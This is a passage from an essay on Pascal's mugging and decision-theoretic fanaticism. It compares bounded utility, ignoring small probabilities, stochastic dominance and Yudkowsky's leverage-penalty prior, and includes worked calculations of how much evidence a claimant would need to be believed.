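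Suspicion of the mugger also doesn't help her with long shots that nobody is offering for gain. The researchers who study positronium may be honest, and the number of lives at stake depends on physics. The leverage penalty might still protect her, because it assigns a low probability to so many lives depending on her $2,000. But if her prior discounts every long shot that heavily, she will never meet one that she wants to take for its payoff alone, and her fanaticism will make little difference to what she does. If even one long shot escapes the discount, she may refuse the mugger and then give her money to that long shot instead.

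## Bounding utility or ignoring small probabilities

Even with a payoff-discounting prior, a fanatic pays the mugger if she allows one chance in 10³⁰ that he will deliver whatever he promises. She can avoid this without changing any of her beliefs, either by limiting how much any outcome is worth to her or by treating tiny probabilities as zero when she makes a decision. Both ideas go back to an eighteenth-century puzzle about gambling.

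### The St. Petersburg game

A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. It pays $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected payoff (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), and there are infinitely many possible prizes, so the expected payoff is infinite. A decision-maker who values every dollar equally should pay any price to play, even though she has a three-in-four chance of winning $4 or less. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in a letter in 1713, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*.

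Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replaces the dollars with happy lives and makes the alternative a donation to a malaria charity. Someone who values every life equally has to prefer the coin, however many people the donation would save.

The puzzle also arises in a finite game. Suppose the casino ends the game after a fixed number of tosses and pays nothing if the player hasn't won by then. Pruss (2023) notes that for any given sacrifice, even a decade of torture, some number of tosses makes the game worth it. A game of up to a million tosses has an expected payoff of $1 million, but the player wins $4 or less three times out of four.

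The mathematician Gabriel Cramér proposed a solution in 1728. He thought that twenty million coins were worth no more to a sensible person than ten million, because ten million would satisfy every reasonable desire. A utility function with such a limit is called bounded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates that if money stops mattering at $17 million, the game is worth a little over $25.

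Cramer also suggested that the value of money might grow with its square root, without a limit. That makes his version of the game, which pays 1, 2, 4 coins and so on, worth about 2.9 coins. But the casino can restore the paradox by paying 4, 16, 64 coins and so on, because the square roots of those payoffs are 2, 4, 8 and so on. The mathematician Karl Menger made this point in 1934, and it applies to any utility function without a limit.

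### Why the axioms imply a limit

The case for bounded utility does not rest only on the wish to resist inflated offers, because the standard axioms of rational preference imply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the axiom systems of Frank Ramsey, of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and of Leonard Savage, and identifies continuity as the crucial assumption. An infinitely valuable salvation violates this axiom in Pascal's Wager.

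The St. Petersburg game violates continuity in the same way. Suppose the decision-maker prefers the game to $4, and $4 to $2. By continuity, a small enough chance of playing the game, with $2 otherwise, must be worse than $4. But if her utility is unbounded, even one chance in a googol of playing has infinite expected utility, so she would prefer it to $4. Only a limit on utility rules out such games. She could instead restrict the axioms to gambles with finitely many prizes, but then they would not apply to the St. Petersburg game.

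The philosopher Vann McGee argued for a limit on utility in *An airtight Dutch book* (1999). A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person accepts one at a time but that together are certain to leave her worse off. The bets below illustrate the idea with the casino's coin, with amounts in units of utility.

| Bet | What she loses | What she wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first heads is on toss 1 | 3 if it is on toss 2 | 1/4 |
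| 2 | 4 if it is on toss 2 | 9 if it is on toss 3 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 10 if it is on toss 3 | 21 if it is on toss 4 | 1/16 |
| 4 | 22 if it is on toss 4 | 45 if it is on toss 5 | 1/32 |

The list continues in the same way, and every bet on it is favourable. But if the first heads is on toss 1, she loses 1. If it is on toss 2, she wins 3 and loses 4, and if it is on toss 3, she wins 9 and loses 10. Whichever toss gives the first heads, she ends up 1 unit worse off.

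The stakes roughly double with each bet, so a decision-maker with bounded utility eventually runs out of bets. Any finite number of the bets is favourable overall, so a mugger could profit only by offering the whole infinite list, which he could never finish. The argument shows that unbounded utility gives inconsistent advice about infinite sets of bets, which is a smaller worry than losing money to a mugger.

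### A utility function with a ceiling

A simple bounded function gives N happy days a utility of

u(N) = N/(N + K).

The utility of N happy days approaches 1 as N grows but never reaches it, and it equals 1/2 when N is K. Suppose Pascal adopts this function with K equal to one million. The one happy day he would give up with his wallet has a utility of about a millionth. The mugger's 1,000 quadrillion days have a utility of almost 1, but Pascal thinks there is only a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of getting them. The offer's expected utility is therefore just under 10⁻¹⁶, equivalent to about nine millionths of a second of happiness. Naming a larger number won't help the mugger, because an offer's expected utility can't exceed the probability that he delivers.

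*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that an immortal being with a limit of 20 billion units of pleasure would eventually reach that limit and stop caring whether it lived or died. This objection applies to a hard cap like Cramér's, but not to N/(N + K), which keeps rising as N grows. The essay's other question, how anyone would choose the limit, is harder to answer, and the table shows what depends on that choice.

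| K, in happy days | Chance at which an unlimited promise is worth one day | Certain reward beyond which she won't take a 1% risk for any improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 990,000 days (2,700 years) |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 99 million days (271,000 years) |
| 10²⁰ | 1 in 10²⁰ | 9.9 × 10²¹ days |

A small K protects the decision-maker from more claimants but makes her cautious sooner, while a large K barely protects her. For example, if Pascal set K at 10²⁰, he would value the mugger's offer at about 99 happy days and hand over his wallet, as he did in Bostrom's dialogue.

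If a claimant knows that the decision-maker has a bounded utility function, he will stop inflating his promises and try to make them more believable. He can also use threats. Suppose losses mirror gains, so that losing N days has a utility of −N/(N + K), where K is one million. If she thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that he can torture her more or less forever, she will give up about 1,000 happy days, or nearly three years, to prevent it.

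### What the ceiling costs

The last column of the table shows the timidity that Beckstead and Thomas describe, which becomes more extreme as the reward grows. With K at one million, someone who is sure of 10¹² happy days would refuse a one-in-a-million risk of losing them, even to gain a googolplex of happy days.

This might be acceptable to someone thinking only about her own life, but it is harder to accept if N counts other people's lives. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) gives the example of a coin toss. If it lands heads, many people get happy lives, and if it lands tails, one person gets a headache. Now suppose the decision-maker could greatly increase the number of happy lives on heads, but then two people would get headaches on tails.

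If K is one million lives and a headache is as bad as losing a millionth of a life, she refuses once the number of happy lives has reached 10¹⁸, because no number of extra lives can then add as much utility as the second headache takes away. If the disutility of bad outcomes is bounded too, one extra lollipop on tails can make up for a vast number of extra miserable lives on heads.

Kosonen also discusses an example in which the decision-maker's choice depends on how good humanity's past was. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the world has already contained 10¹² happy lives and a 10% chance that it has contained only a million. One plan adds a billion lives in the first case, and another adds ten in the second. With K at one million, she chooses the 10% chance of adding ten lives over the 90% chance of adding a billion. The second plan has more than 200 times the expected utility of the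 first, because a world with 10¹² lives is already so close to the utility limit that a billion more add almost no utility.

She can avoid this by applying the limit only to what her own choice adds, but then her valuations depend on what counts as one choice. Saving 10¹² people on each of ten occasions would be worth about ten times as much as saving 10¹³ people at once.

A ceiling on total welfare can even lead her to choose a plan that is worse for everyone. Suppose K is 100 happy days and two people are affected. Under the first plan, both get 100 days if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Under the second, one of them gets 99 days and the other gets nothing, depending on the coin. Each person can expect 50 days from the first plan and 49.5 from the second. But the first plan has an expected utility of half of 200/300, or 0.33, and the second has a utility of 99/199, or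 0.50. She picks the second because it guarantees a total of 99 days. Kosonen proves that bounded theories always have consequences of this kind when combined with the view that a population with more total well-being is better.

### Treating small chances as zero

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed a different solution to his own puzzle, writing that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they might pay. The naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people ignore. The philosopher Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. This was the difference between the chances of dying within a day at 47 and at 37, and he thought nobody would worry about it.

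The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) and named it Nicolausian discounting. Kosonen reports that Monton's threshold is 1 in 2 quadrillion, though Monton thinks each person may choose their own within reason. The St. Petersburg game is worth $13 under Buffon's threshold, because only the first 13 prizes are probable enough to count, and $50 under Monton's. Pascal's probability of 1 in 10¹⁶ is below both thresholds, so he can refuse the mugger however large the promised payoff is.

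Monton argues that in cases like these, people who maximise expected utility will very likely end up poor and close to death, needlessly. In Kosonen's example, Satan offers to toss a coin for the whole of humanity. Heads will bring an unimaginable number of happy planets, and tails will bring fifty years of agony, followed by the same offer again. He can repeat this 20 million times before the Earth becomes uninhabitable, and the chance that the coin ever lands heads is one in a googolplex. A Pascal with unbounded utility accepts every time, and the result is almost certainly a billion years of torture. Even a billion years is too short for maximising expected utility to give good results here, although people often defend it on the grounds that it does so in the long run.

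The threshold is hard to justify for chances close to it. Kosonen notes, following Beckstead and Thomas, that a decision-maker who uses Monton's threshold would still give up any sure good for a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of a large enough finite payoff, so she is still fanatical about chances that just reach the threshold. Kosonen suggests that a vague threshold might soften the problem, but a claimant could still make himself slightly more believable and then promise as much as he likes. Pascal's 1 in 10¹⁶ is only a factor of five below Monton's threshold. If the mugger called three coin tosses correctly, and Pascal thought that a real magician would always get them right, Pascal's probability would rise by a factor of eight, which is enough to pass the threshold.

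### Outcomes, states and tails

A rule for ignoring small probabilities must also specify what they are probabilities of. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1,000, and a wheel has 2,000 equally likely numbers. On a plain ticket, numbers 1,001 to 2,000 pay $100 each. A fancy ticket pays the same plus a bonus of one cent for 1,001, two cents for 1,002, and so on, up to $10 for 2,000. Numbers 1 to 1,000 pay nothing on either ticket. The fancy ticket is clearly better, but whether the decision-maker prefers it depends on what she applies the threshold to.

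- **Ignoring outcomes.** Each prize on the fancy ticket has a 1 in 2,000 chance, so she ignores them all and values the ticket at nothing. The plain ticket has a 50% chance of paying $100, so it is worth $50 to her. She picks the worse ticket. It doesn't help to let ignored outcomes break ties, because the tickets aren't tied.
- **Ignoring states.** A state is a way the world might turn out, such as the wheel stopping at 1,347. She now ignores the same states for both tickets, which is fairer. But if every number is a separate state, she ignores everything, and if "a winning number" is one state, she ignores nothing. She needs a further rule for grouping the numbers.
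- **Trimming tails.** She ranks each ticket's payoffs from worst to best and drops the most extreme 1 in 1,000 at each end, as a trimmed mean does with data. This removes two numbers at each end. The plain ticket is worth $50 and the fancy one about $52.50, so she picks the better ticket, however finely anyone describes the prizes.

Trimming is the best of these methods, but when the prize is large, it makes decisions very sensitive to tiny changes in probability near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and someone offers a decision-maker exactly that chance of 10²⁰ happy days. She trims the whole prize, so she values the offer at nothing. If the chance rises by 1 in 10¹⁵, a billionth of the original chance, only that increase counts after trimming, but she now values the offer at 100,000 happy days. With a larger prize, an even smaller increase could change her decision.

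In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for choosing which outcomes to ignore, including tail trimming, either gives verdicts as fanatical as those the decision-maker wanted to avoid or makes her preferences circular, so that she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

The same trade-off appears when the decision-maker weighs moral theories against each other. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) finds that a trimmed mean of the theories' verdicts only partly protects her from an extreme theory that she barely believes, while the median protects her completely.

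### Slicing a risk

The result can also depend on how she divides a risk. The EA Forum's entry on Pascal's mugging gives the example of a 1 in 100 chance of an existential catastrophe in a century, which is about a 1 in 5.2 billion chance each minute. If she ignores probabilities below one in a million, she will never spend even a cent on prevention when she decides minute by minute, but she may spend a great deal when she decides once for the whole century.

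*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* shows how ignoring small probabilities could ruin a decision-maker. Suppose she ignores any chance of 1 in 20 or less. A friend suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On any number up to 19 he pays her a penny, and on a 20 she gives him everything she owns. She ignores the chance of a 20, so she plays. If they roll a hundred times, she has a 99.4% chance of losing everything, and she will have won less than a dollar before that happens.

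A lower threshold helps a great deal, although the essay claims it doesn't because the friend can use a die with more sides. With Monton's threshold, the die needs two quadrillion sides. If the decision-maker played once a second for 80 years, she would win about $25 million, with roughly a 1 in 800,000 chance of ruin. Many careful people would accept that risk. The game becomes dangerous again only if the friend can roll the die quadrillions of times, perhaps by computer.

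Yoaav Isaacs objected in 2016 that anyone who ignores small probabilities but still respects dominance has to accept unlimited risk for very little reward.

The natural reply is to add up the risks before comparing them with the threshold. She should judge a hundred rolls as one gamble and a century of minutes as one policy. This works well for her own choices but is more awkward when the risk is spread over many people. In an example from Kosonen, an asteroid is heading for the Earth and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose there are 100,000 systems, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of success. If they all fire, there is a 99.3% chance that the Earth survives. If every operator uses Buffon's threshold, nobody fires. The operators can solve this by considering what they can do together, but then whether an operator should fire depends on how many strangers also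 have a system, even if she can't influence them.

Muggers can also exploit a policy of adding up chances. Suppose ten of them approach Pascal, each asking for a tenth of his wallet, and he gives each an independent 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of being a real magician. Each chance is below Monton's threshold, but the chance that at least one of the ten is real is about 1 in 10¹⁵, which is above it. If Pascal adds up his risks to avoid the die game, then to be consistent he must add up these chances too, and he pays. He can still say that the chances aren't independent, since either magic exists or it doesn't, and a tenth man telling the same story adds little to the combined chance.

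### Paying to keep a ticket

Ignoring small probabilities also makes a decision-maker vulnerable to money pumps. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, explains that a person in a money pump pays for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what choices she would face.

Kosonen describes a case with lottery tickets. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and the lottery draws seven numbers, one after another. The decision-maker has a ticket that pays $10,000 if she has guessed the first five correctly, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If she has, the organiser will offer to exchange her ticket for one that pays $1 billion if the last two are also right, which has a 1 in 100 chance.

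1. If her first five numbers come up, the new ticket will have a 1 in 100 chance of paying $1 billion. That is worth $10 million to her, so she will give up her $10,000 for it. She knows this in advance.
2. Before the draw, she therefore expects to end up with the billion-dollar ticket if she ends up with anything. Its chance of winning is 1 in 10 million, which is below her threshold, so she considers it worthless. Her own ticket, if she could be sure of keeping it, would be worth ten cents.
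3. The organiser says that for five cents he will promise not to offer the exchange. She pays.

She could have kept her ticket for free by refusing the exchange. Kosonen uses the example against a related view, on which a decision-maker ignores whatever she knows won't happen, but it works equally well against a threshold. The trap works because she violates the independence axiom, which implies that if she prefers one prize to another, she should also prefer a 1 in 100,000 chance of the first to the same chance of the second. Here the smaller chance pushes the better prize below her threshold, so her preference reverses.

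She could escape by deciding before the draw to refuse the exchange and sticking to that decision. But if her five numbers came up, she would have to turn down a 1 in 100 chance of $1 billion for the sake of $10,000. In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) considers various ways to avoid exploitation and concludes that the money pump for independence undermines the case for ignoring small probabilities.

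Arguments like this usually assume that the decision-maker expects to choose rationally later even if she has just chosen irrationally. Someone who refuses to pay the five cents, for example, has to predict what she would do next. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, construct a money pump that doesn't need this assumption. It applies to people who care whether they know the odds of a bet, so it doesn't establish the same result for thresholds, but it suggests that rejecting the assumption may not be a reliable way to avoid such arguments.

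Fanatics are vulnerable to money pumps too. A fanatic with a ticket for a St. Petersburg game would swap whatever it pays, plus $100, for a new ticket. Kosonen points out that, knowing this, she will pay $50 in advance to receive no further offers, though she too could have kept her ticket for free. A decision-maker who maximises a bounded utility function avoids both money pumps, because they exploit violations of axioms that she satisfies. This is the best argument for bounding utility, and whether it outweighs the headache and lollipop cases depends on how much weight she gives to consistency across a series of choices.

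### Letting uncertainty set the threshold

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2019) proposes a rule that requires neither a ceiling on utility nor a chosen probability threshold. The decision-maker must reject any option that is stochastically dominated, meaning that another option gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. She may choose any of the remaining options.

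On its own, this rule is very permissive. It lets her save one person for certain instead of taking a 99% chance of saving a million, because the certain option is more likely to save at least one. But if she cares about the total value in the world, her uncertainty about how much value already exists can make one option dominant, as in Wilkinson's argument about ancient Egypt. Tarsney uses the same effect to limit fanaticism.

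Suppose her uncertainty about the value of the rest of the world follows a Cauchy distribution, with an even chance that the value is within a billion lives of her central estimate. The table compares each of three gambles with saving one life for certain.

| Gamble | Expected lives saved | Must she prefer it to one certain life? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of saving 20 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 in a million chance of saving 10 million | 10 | Yes |
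| 1 in a trillion chance of saving 10³⁰ | 10¹⁸ | No |

She may refuse the last gamble because it doesn't dominate saving one life for certain. Saving that life raises the chance that the world's total value reaches her central estimate by about 1 in 3 billion. The gamble has only a 1 in a trillion chance of success, so it can't raise that chance by more than 1 in a trillion, however many lives it would save. With this much uncertainty, she never has to accept a gamble whose probability of success is below about 1 in 1.4 billion, whatever the payoff.

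Tarsney proves that any option with a higher expected value becomes dominant if there is enough background uncertainty of the right kind. More uncertainty is needed when the option's advantage depends on a smaller probability of a more extreme payoff. A rule that only requires a decision-maker to choose dominant options therefore agrees with expected value about most ordinary choices but lets her decline the mugger's offer. It also gives a reason for where the cutoff for small probabilities falls, because the cutoff depends on her uncertainty about the world.

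Kosonen objects that the rule still sometimes requires fanatical choices. This follows from the same result, since if the decision-maker's uncertainty were a million times wider, the cutoff would be a million times lower. The rule may also be too weak for someone who cares only about herself, because she is much less uncertain about her own life than about the universe. Without enough uncertainty, the rule permits bad choices in ordinary gambles.

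A claimant who knows that she follows this rule can still ask, because it allows her either to pay him or to refuse. For the rule to require payment, he would have to make her more uncertain about the world's value. If he wants one life's worth of resources and she gives him a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of being genuine, she must think it as likely as not that her estimate of that value is wrong by about 10¹⁶ lives. He therefore has to make her seriously unsure how large the world is. Mentioning an outer universe that she thinks almost certainly doesn't exist isn't enough, because a slight suspicion barely changes the chance that one more life makes the difference near her central estimate.

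## When the claimant produces evidence

Bostrom's mugger claims magical powers but never uses them. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky imagines a mugger who does. A shabby stranger asks a physicist for five dollars and promises to save a googolplex lives in return. She assigns a prior probability of about 1/N to being able to affect N people, which here is about one in a googolplex, so she refuses.

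A wind rises, and the stranger's clothes turn into black robes with tiny galaxies inside them. The sky tears open to show an image of him at a keyboard. People in the next street scream, so she isn't the only one who sees it. He points out a green button that he says will save the googolplex lives and asks again for the five dollars. She still refuses, and he vanishes. She can now believe that he comes from outside her universe, but not that her money will save so many people.

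She argues that only a likelihood ratio of about a googolplex can overcome a prior of one in a googolplex, and that no human experience provides a ratio that large. Yudkowsky calls her a Muggle, the Harry Potter books' word for a person without magic. She was sensible to dismiss the stranger's words because of her prior, but now she ignores a hole in the sky for the same reason.

### How much a lifetime can prove

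In a second version of the dialogue, the decision-maker estimates the strongest evidence a person could ever receive. She assumes that her senses deliver a megabit per second for a century, and that each bit has at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong. She concludes that the likelihood ratio can't exceed 10 to the power of 10²⁶.

Her assumptions give a much lower limit. A bit with a one-in-a-trillion chance of error can multiply the odds by at most about a trillion, which adds 12 digits to the likelihood ratio. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so she receives about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, and the likelihood ratio has at most about 38 quadrillion digits. Yudkowsky's figure has more than two billion times as many digits. It is still a valid upper limit, though a very loose one, and he offers it only as "the absurdly most".

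The assumed bandwidth makes little difference. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human senses gather at least a gigabit per second, while behaviour has a throughput of about 10 bits per second. The table applies the same error rate to all three speeds.

| Bits per second | Digits in the largest possible likelihood ratio after a century |
|---|---|
| 10 (behaviour) | 380 billion |
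| 1 million (Yudkowsky's assumption) | 38 quadrillion |
| 1 billion (the senses) | 38 quintillion |
| Needed for a googolplex | A googol |

This limit exists because her senses can be wrong; probability theory alone does not impose it. Had she assigned a prior probability of one in a googolplex to seeing a torn sky if the stranger was lying, one glance at it would convince her.

Her senses can also be wrong about everything at once, as when she is dreaming or drugged, so the real limit on the evidence is far lower than the table suggests. If she has a one-in-a-trillion chance of hallucinating a scene like this one, the scene can't have a likelihood ratio above a trillion, however long and detailed it is. Similarly, the chance that a computer is faulty limits how confident repeated tests can make us that a number is prime.

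Her refusal is less stubborn than it looks. If the stranger is telling the truth, the universe contains at least a googolplex people. Even if only one person in 10³⁰ ever hallucinates this scene, the number of people who hallucinate it still has almost a googol digits. By the counting argument behind the leverage penalty, only about a hundred people in a universe that large can really be in her position. So nearly everyone who sees the sky open and hears this offer is mistaken about it.

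### A theory with too many descendants

A few days later, a colleague shows the physicist equations that explain dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. The equations are simple and fit petabytes of telescope data. But if they are right, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to run computations and create about a googolplex people. Whether those people ever exist depends on whether humanity destroys itself first, so the equations imply that people alive today could affect a googolplex lives. The physicist concludes that the equations must be wrong.

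More data can't change the physicist's mind. A petabyte is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, and even if each one doubled the odds in favour of the equations, the likelihood ratio would have only about 2.4 quadrillion digits. Her colleague suggests that the effects of her actions on the distant future might cancel out exactly. She replies that only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so one person's share of the influence could hardly be below one in ten trillion. Dividing a googolplex by ten trillion removes only 13 of its googol digits.

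This is worse than refusing the stranger, because nobody is trying to take her money. She rejects a theory about the expansion of space because of what people might one day do with it.

The counting argument doesn't require the physicist to reject the physics, because it limits only how many people can be pivotal, not how many can exist. She could accept the equations and doubt that she lives near the start of history, since a future with a googolplex people has room for vast numbers who merely dream that they do. Or she could conclude that the future no longer depends on anything people do now. It would be very odd to learn either from telescope data.

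The difficulty arises only with extremely large numbers. Yudkowsky applies the leverage penalty to the universe as astronomers describe it, which he very roughly estimates could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. About a hundred billion humans have lived, and the chance of being one of them, with so much depending on them, is around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming such low odds takes about 226 bits of evidence, which a stream of one megabit per second supplies in less than a thousandth of a second. Looking around a room on Earth provides enough, unless future civilisations run huge numbers of simulations of their ancestors. The number of bits required grows with the number of digits in N, so evidence can realistically overcome the penalty for 10⁸⁰ but not for a googolplex.

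### Paying without believing

Yudkowsky later noticed that a decision-maker with a 1/N prior can pay the stranger without believing him. In the second dialogue, the stranger promises to save 3↑↑↑3 people, and she starts with a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 that he is telling the truth. Then she sees the sky open. That morning she would have given this less than a one-in-a-billion chance, so she treats it as evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least a billion. Her probability rises to a billion divided by 3↑↑↑3. She tells the stranger she is sure he is lying and hands him five dollars, because the payment now saves a billion lives on average.

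The number of people cancels out. If a promise is worth c before the evidence, her prior is c/N. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of L raises this to about cL/N, and multiplying by N gives an expected value of cL. She would value the offer exactly as much if he had promised to save 3↑↑↑4 people. (The formula stops working once the promise has become probable, since it can't be worth more than N.)

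The table compares this response with the other defences. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day, and the mugger promises at least 10¹⁸ days. In the first three rows, Pascal puts the mugger's chance of keeping his word at the original 1 in 10¹⁶. In the last row, a 1/N prior makes every promise worth a thousandth of a day.

| Pascal's defence | Likelihood ratio at which he pays | Likelihood ratio at which he thinks the promise is as likely true as false |
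|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (he needs no evidence) | 10¹⁶ |
| Ignoring chances below 1 in 2 quadrillion | 5 | 10¹⁶ |
| Bounded utility, with K at one million days | 10 billion | 10¹⁶ |
| 1/N prior | 1,000 | 10²¹ for 10¹⁸ days, more than any experience can provide for a googolplex |

Only the 1/N prior makes Pascal need more evidence to believe a larger promise. But under that prior he pays on far less evidence than he needs to believe the promise, and on much less than he would need to pay if his utility were bounded.

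Yudkowsky finds the proportional response less stupid than ignoring the sky, but he calls the reasoning suspicious and "overly clever". He is uneasy about someone handing over money while claiming to be almost perfectly certain it will do no good.

His figure of a billion lives is also too high for the prior he recommends, because it leaves out the complexity penalty. If the stranger's story takes 100 bits to describe, the offer is initially worth less than 10⁻²³ dollars, at $10 million a life. Billion-to-one evidence raises that to less than 10⁻¹⁴ dollars, so the decision-maker keeps her money even after seeing the sky tear open. If the story takes only 50 bits, the same evidence makes the offer worth about $9 and she pays. Nobody knows how many bits it takes to describe a being who runs universes, so she can't clearly tell from the combined prior whether to pay.

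### Revising the prior instead

Yudkowsky says that if the sky opened, he would instead decide that his tiny prior for the story had been a mistake, hand over the five dollars, and listen to what the stranger had to say about estimating probabilities.

He defends this by appealing to calibration. When a hypothesis is false, evidence that favours it by ten billion to one should turn up at most once in ten billion opportunities, or about once in 27 million years with one opportunity a day. So if someone gives a hypothesis a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then meets evidence that seems this strong, she shouldn't just raise her probability to 10⁻⁹⁰. It is more likely that the evidence is weaker than it looks or that 10⁻¹⁰⁰ was a mistake.

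The stranger can reply that Yudkowsky should take him seriously now if he would do so after seeing the sky open. A coherent person's probability for a story can't be lower than the chance of seeing some evidence multiplied by the probability they would give the story after seeing it. Suppose Yudkowsky gives the sky a one-in-a-billion chance of opening, and would give the story a 1% chance of being true if it did. He must then already give the story at least a one-in-100-billion chance. Multiplied by 3↑↑↑3 lives, that is enough to make him pay while the sky is still normal.

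Yudkowsky admits that he is being incoherent and attributes this to his limited computing power. Someone who accepts a set of axioms may give a theorem a 50% chance of being true because he can't see whether it follows from them. If he then sees a lemma that connects the two, he may give the lemma and the theorem together a 90% chance. His probabilities were inconsistent, but he couldn't have known that until he saw the lemma. Yudkowsky argues that he may likewise discover an error in his prior when the sky opens. The stranger has to show him the evidence and can't just ask him to imagine it.

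The comparison isn't quite right, because the mathematician can't tell in advance what the lemma will be, while Yudkowsky already knows how he would react to the sky. A bookmaker could exploit this by buying from him, for next to nothing, a ticket that pays $100 if the sky opens and the stranger's story is true. If the sky then opens, Yudkowsky gives the story a 1% chance, so he buys the ticket back for about $1. He has lost about a dollar whether or not the story is true. But he loses nothing unless the sky opens, so this mistake costs him much less than paying every stranger who asks.

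The greater danger is that Yudkowsky has no rule for choosing the new prior. He concedes that his proposal is "formally a tad underspecified". If the revised probability doesn't fall as the promised payoff grows, the stranger can open the sky first and then promise as much as he likes, which leaves Yudkowsky as exploitable as Pascal. Yudkowsky also shouldn't let the stranger, who stands to gain from the revision, teach him how to estimate probabilities.

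### When a liar could open the sky

Under a payoff-discounting prior, a claimant has no reason to name a larger number but a strong reason to produce better evidence. If a false claimant would put on a particular display with probability q, the likelihood ratio is at most 1/q, as with a bare request for money. For example, if one false claimant in 10,000 would stage the display, it can multiply the odds that the claim is true by at most 10,000.

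Whether that is enough to win $5 depends on how much the decision-maker valued the offer beforehand. The table assumes N is large enough for the promise to remain improbable.

| Worth of the offer before the display | Likelihood ratio needed to justify $5 | Most the offer can be worth after the display |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 5 | $10,000 |
| 1 cent | 500 | $100 |
| A twentieth of a cent | 10,000 | $5 |
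| 8 × 10⁻²⁴ dollars (a 100-bit story about saving lives) | 6 × 10²³ | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ dollars |

If the decision-maker already valued the offer at close to its price, a fairly ordinary trick is enough to persuade them to pay. Someone who valued it at a cent before the display might pay as much as $100 afterward, so the claimant should raise his price instead of the payoff he promises.

The decision-maker may well be right to pay the claimant if she knows q, the fraction of impostors who would stage such a display. Suppose the offer was worth a cent to her before the display. If she thinks that one impostor in 10,000 would stage it, she now values the offer at $100, but if one in 100 actually would, it is worth no more than $1. At a price of $5, the offer is worth buying only if fewer than one impostor in 500 would stage the display. The claimant knows more about staging than she does, and her own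 policy also affects q, because impostors who can stage a display will seek out someone known to pay for it. She therefore has to estimate how many would stage one once they knew that it worked.

Asking for a second display helps only if the impostors who can stage the first one might fail at the second. Suppose one in ten of the impostors who can stage the first display can stage anything the decision-maker asks for. Then no number of further displays will push the likelihood ratio above 100,000. The same limit applies to witnesses from a line-up that may be biased.

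A display that takes more effort than the prize is worth keeps impostors away, which gives the decision-maker a separate reason to pay the man who opened the sky. Ordinary liars can't copy him, and anyone who could would have easier ways to get five dollars, so paying him doesn't encourage ordinary liars to try. This applies Tetenov's rule to the claimant's display. The decision-maker can follow the rule without any opinion about the 3↑↑↑3 people, so a claimant gains nothing by raising their number.

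The argument has limits. A liar who collects from a whole crowd can afford a display that costs far more than $5. A being with real powers might also want something other than money, such as his conference video. And the argument can't replace a prior that discounts large payoffs, because a decision-maker with unbounded utility and no such prior pays before she sees any evidence.

The torn sky is evidence that the stranger has extraordinary powers, but his offer also requires that he keep his word and that her five dollars make the difference. He could have the same powers and save nobody, or have already decided whether to press the button. Either possibility would explain the sky as well as an honest offer would, so the display doesn't favour the honest version. The leverage penalty makes the honest version relatively less probable, because no lives depend on her if he is lying.

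Suppose the honest and dishonest versions would be equally probable without the leverage penalty. With the penalty, the dishonest version is about N times as probable, no matter how spectacular the display. Her probability that he is honest therefore can't rise above about 1/N, so her five dollars will save at most about one life on average. If she values a life at $10 million, she might still pay, but more magic can't raise that average to a billion lives. To raise it further, he would need evidence of his honesty, such as a record of keeping promises when breaking them would have benefited him more.

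### A prior made for adversaries

The decision-maker might do better to first work out whether she is dealing with an adversary and then choose her prior accordingly. Shmi (2022), in *Desiderata for an Adversarial Prior*, a forum post from 9 November of that year, lists three properties such a prior would probably have:

- When no adversary is involved, it becomes Solomonoff's universal prior, the complexity penalty that Yudkowsky started from.
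- It severely penalises an attack by an adversary less intelligent than the decision-maker, and more so the wider the gap between them.
- It can't distinguish an attack by a vastly more intelligent adversary from a situation with no adversary.

Shmi accepts that the outcome depends on how clever the mugger is, ranging from a stupid one who leaves with nothing to a very clever one who takes the money without the victim realising what happened. The post contains no formula, and Shmi claims no expertise in the subject.

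The third property is realistic, but combining it with the first is dangerous. If a brilliant adversary looks exactly like no adversary, the decision-maker falls back on the universal prior, which lets a short description of a huge number manipulate her. She should instead consider how common brilliant adversaries are. Suppose 98 claimants in 100 are clumsy liars, one is a brilliant liar and one is honest. After she has caught all the clumsy liars, each remaining claimant still has only a 50% chance of being honest. If brilliant liars are more likely than honest people to make enormous promises, the chance is lower for those promises.

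The claimant's intelligence is also an indirect measure of the danger of deception. The decision-maker needs to know whether a liar could have produced the evidence she has seen, and an unintelligent liar with a good projector might be able to.

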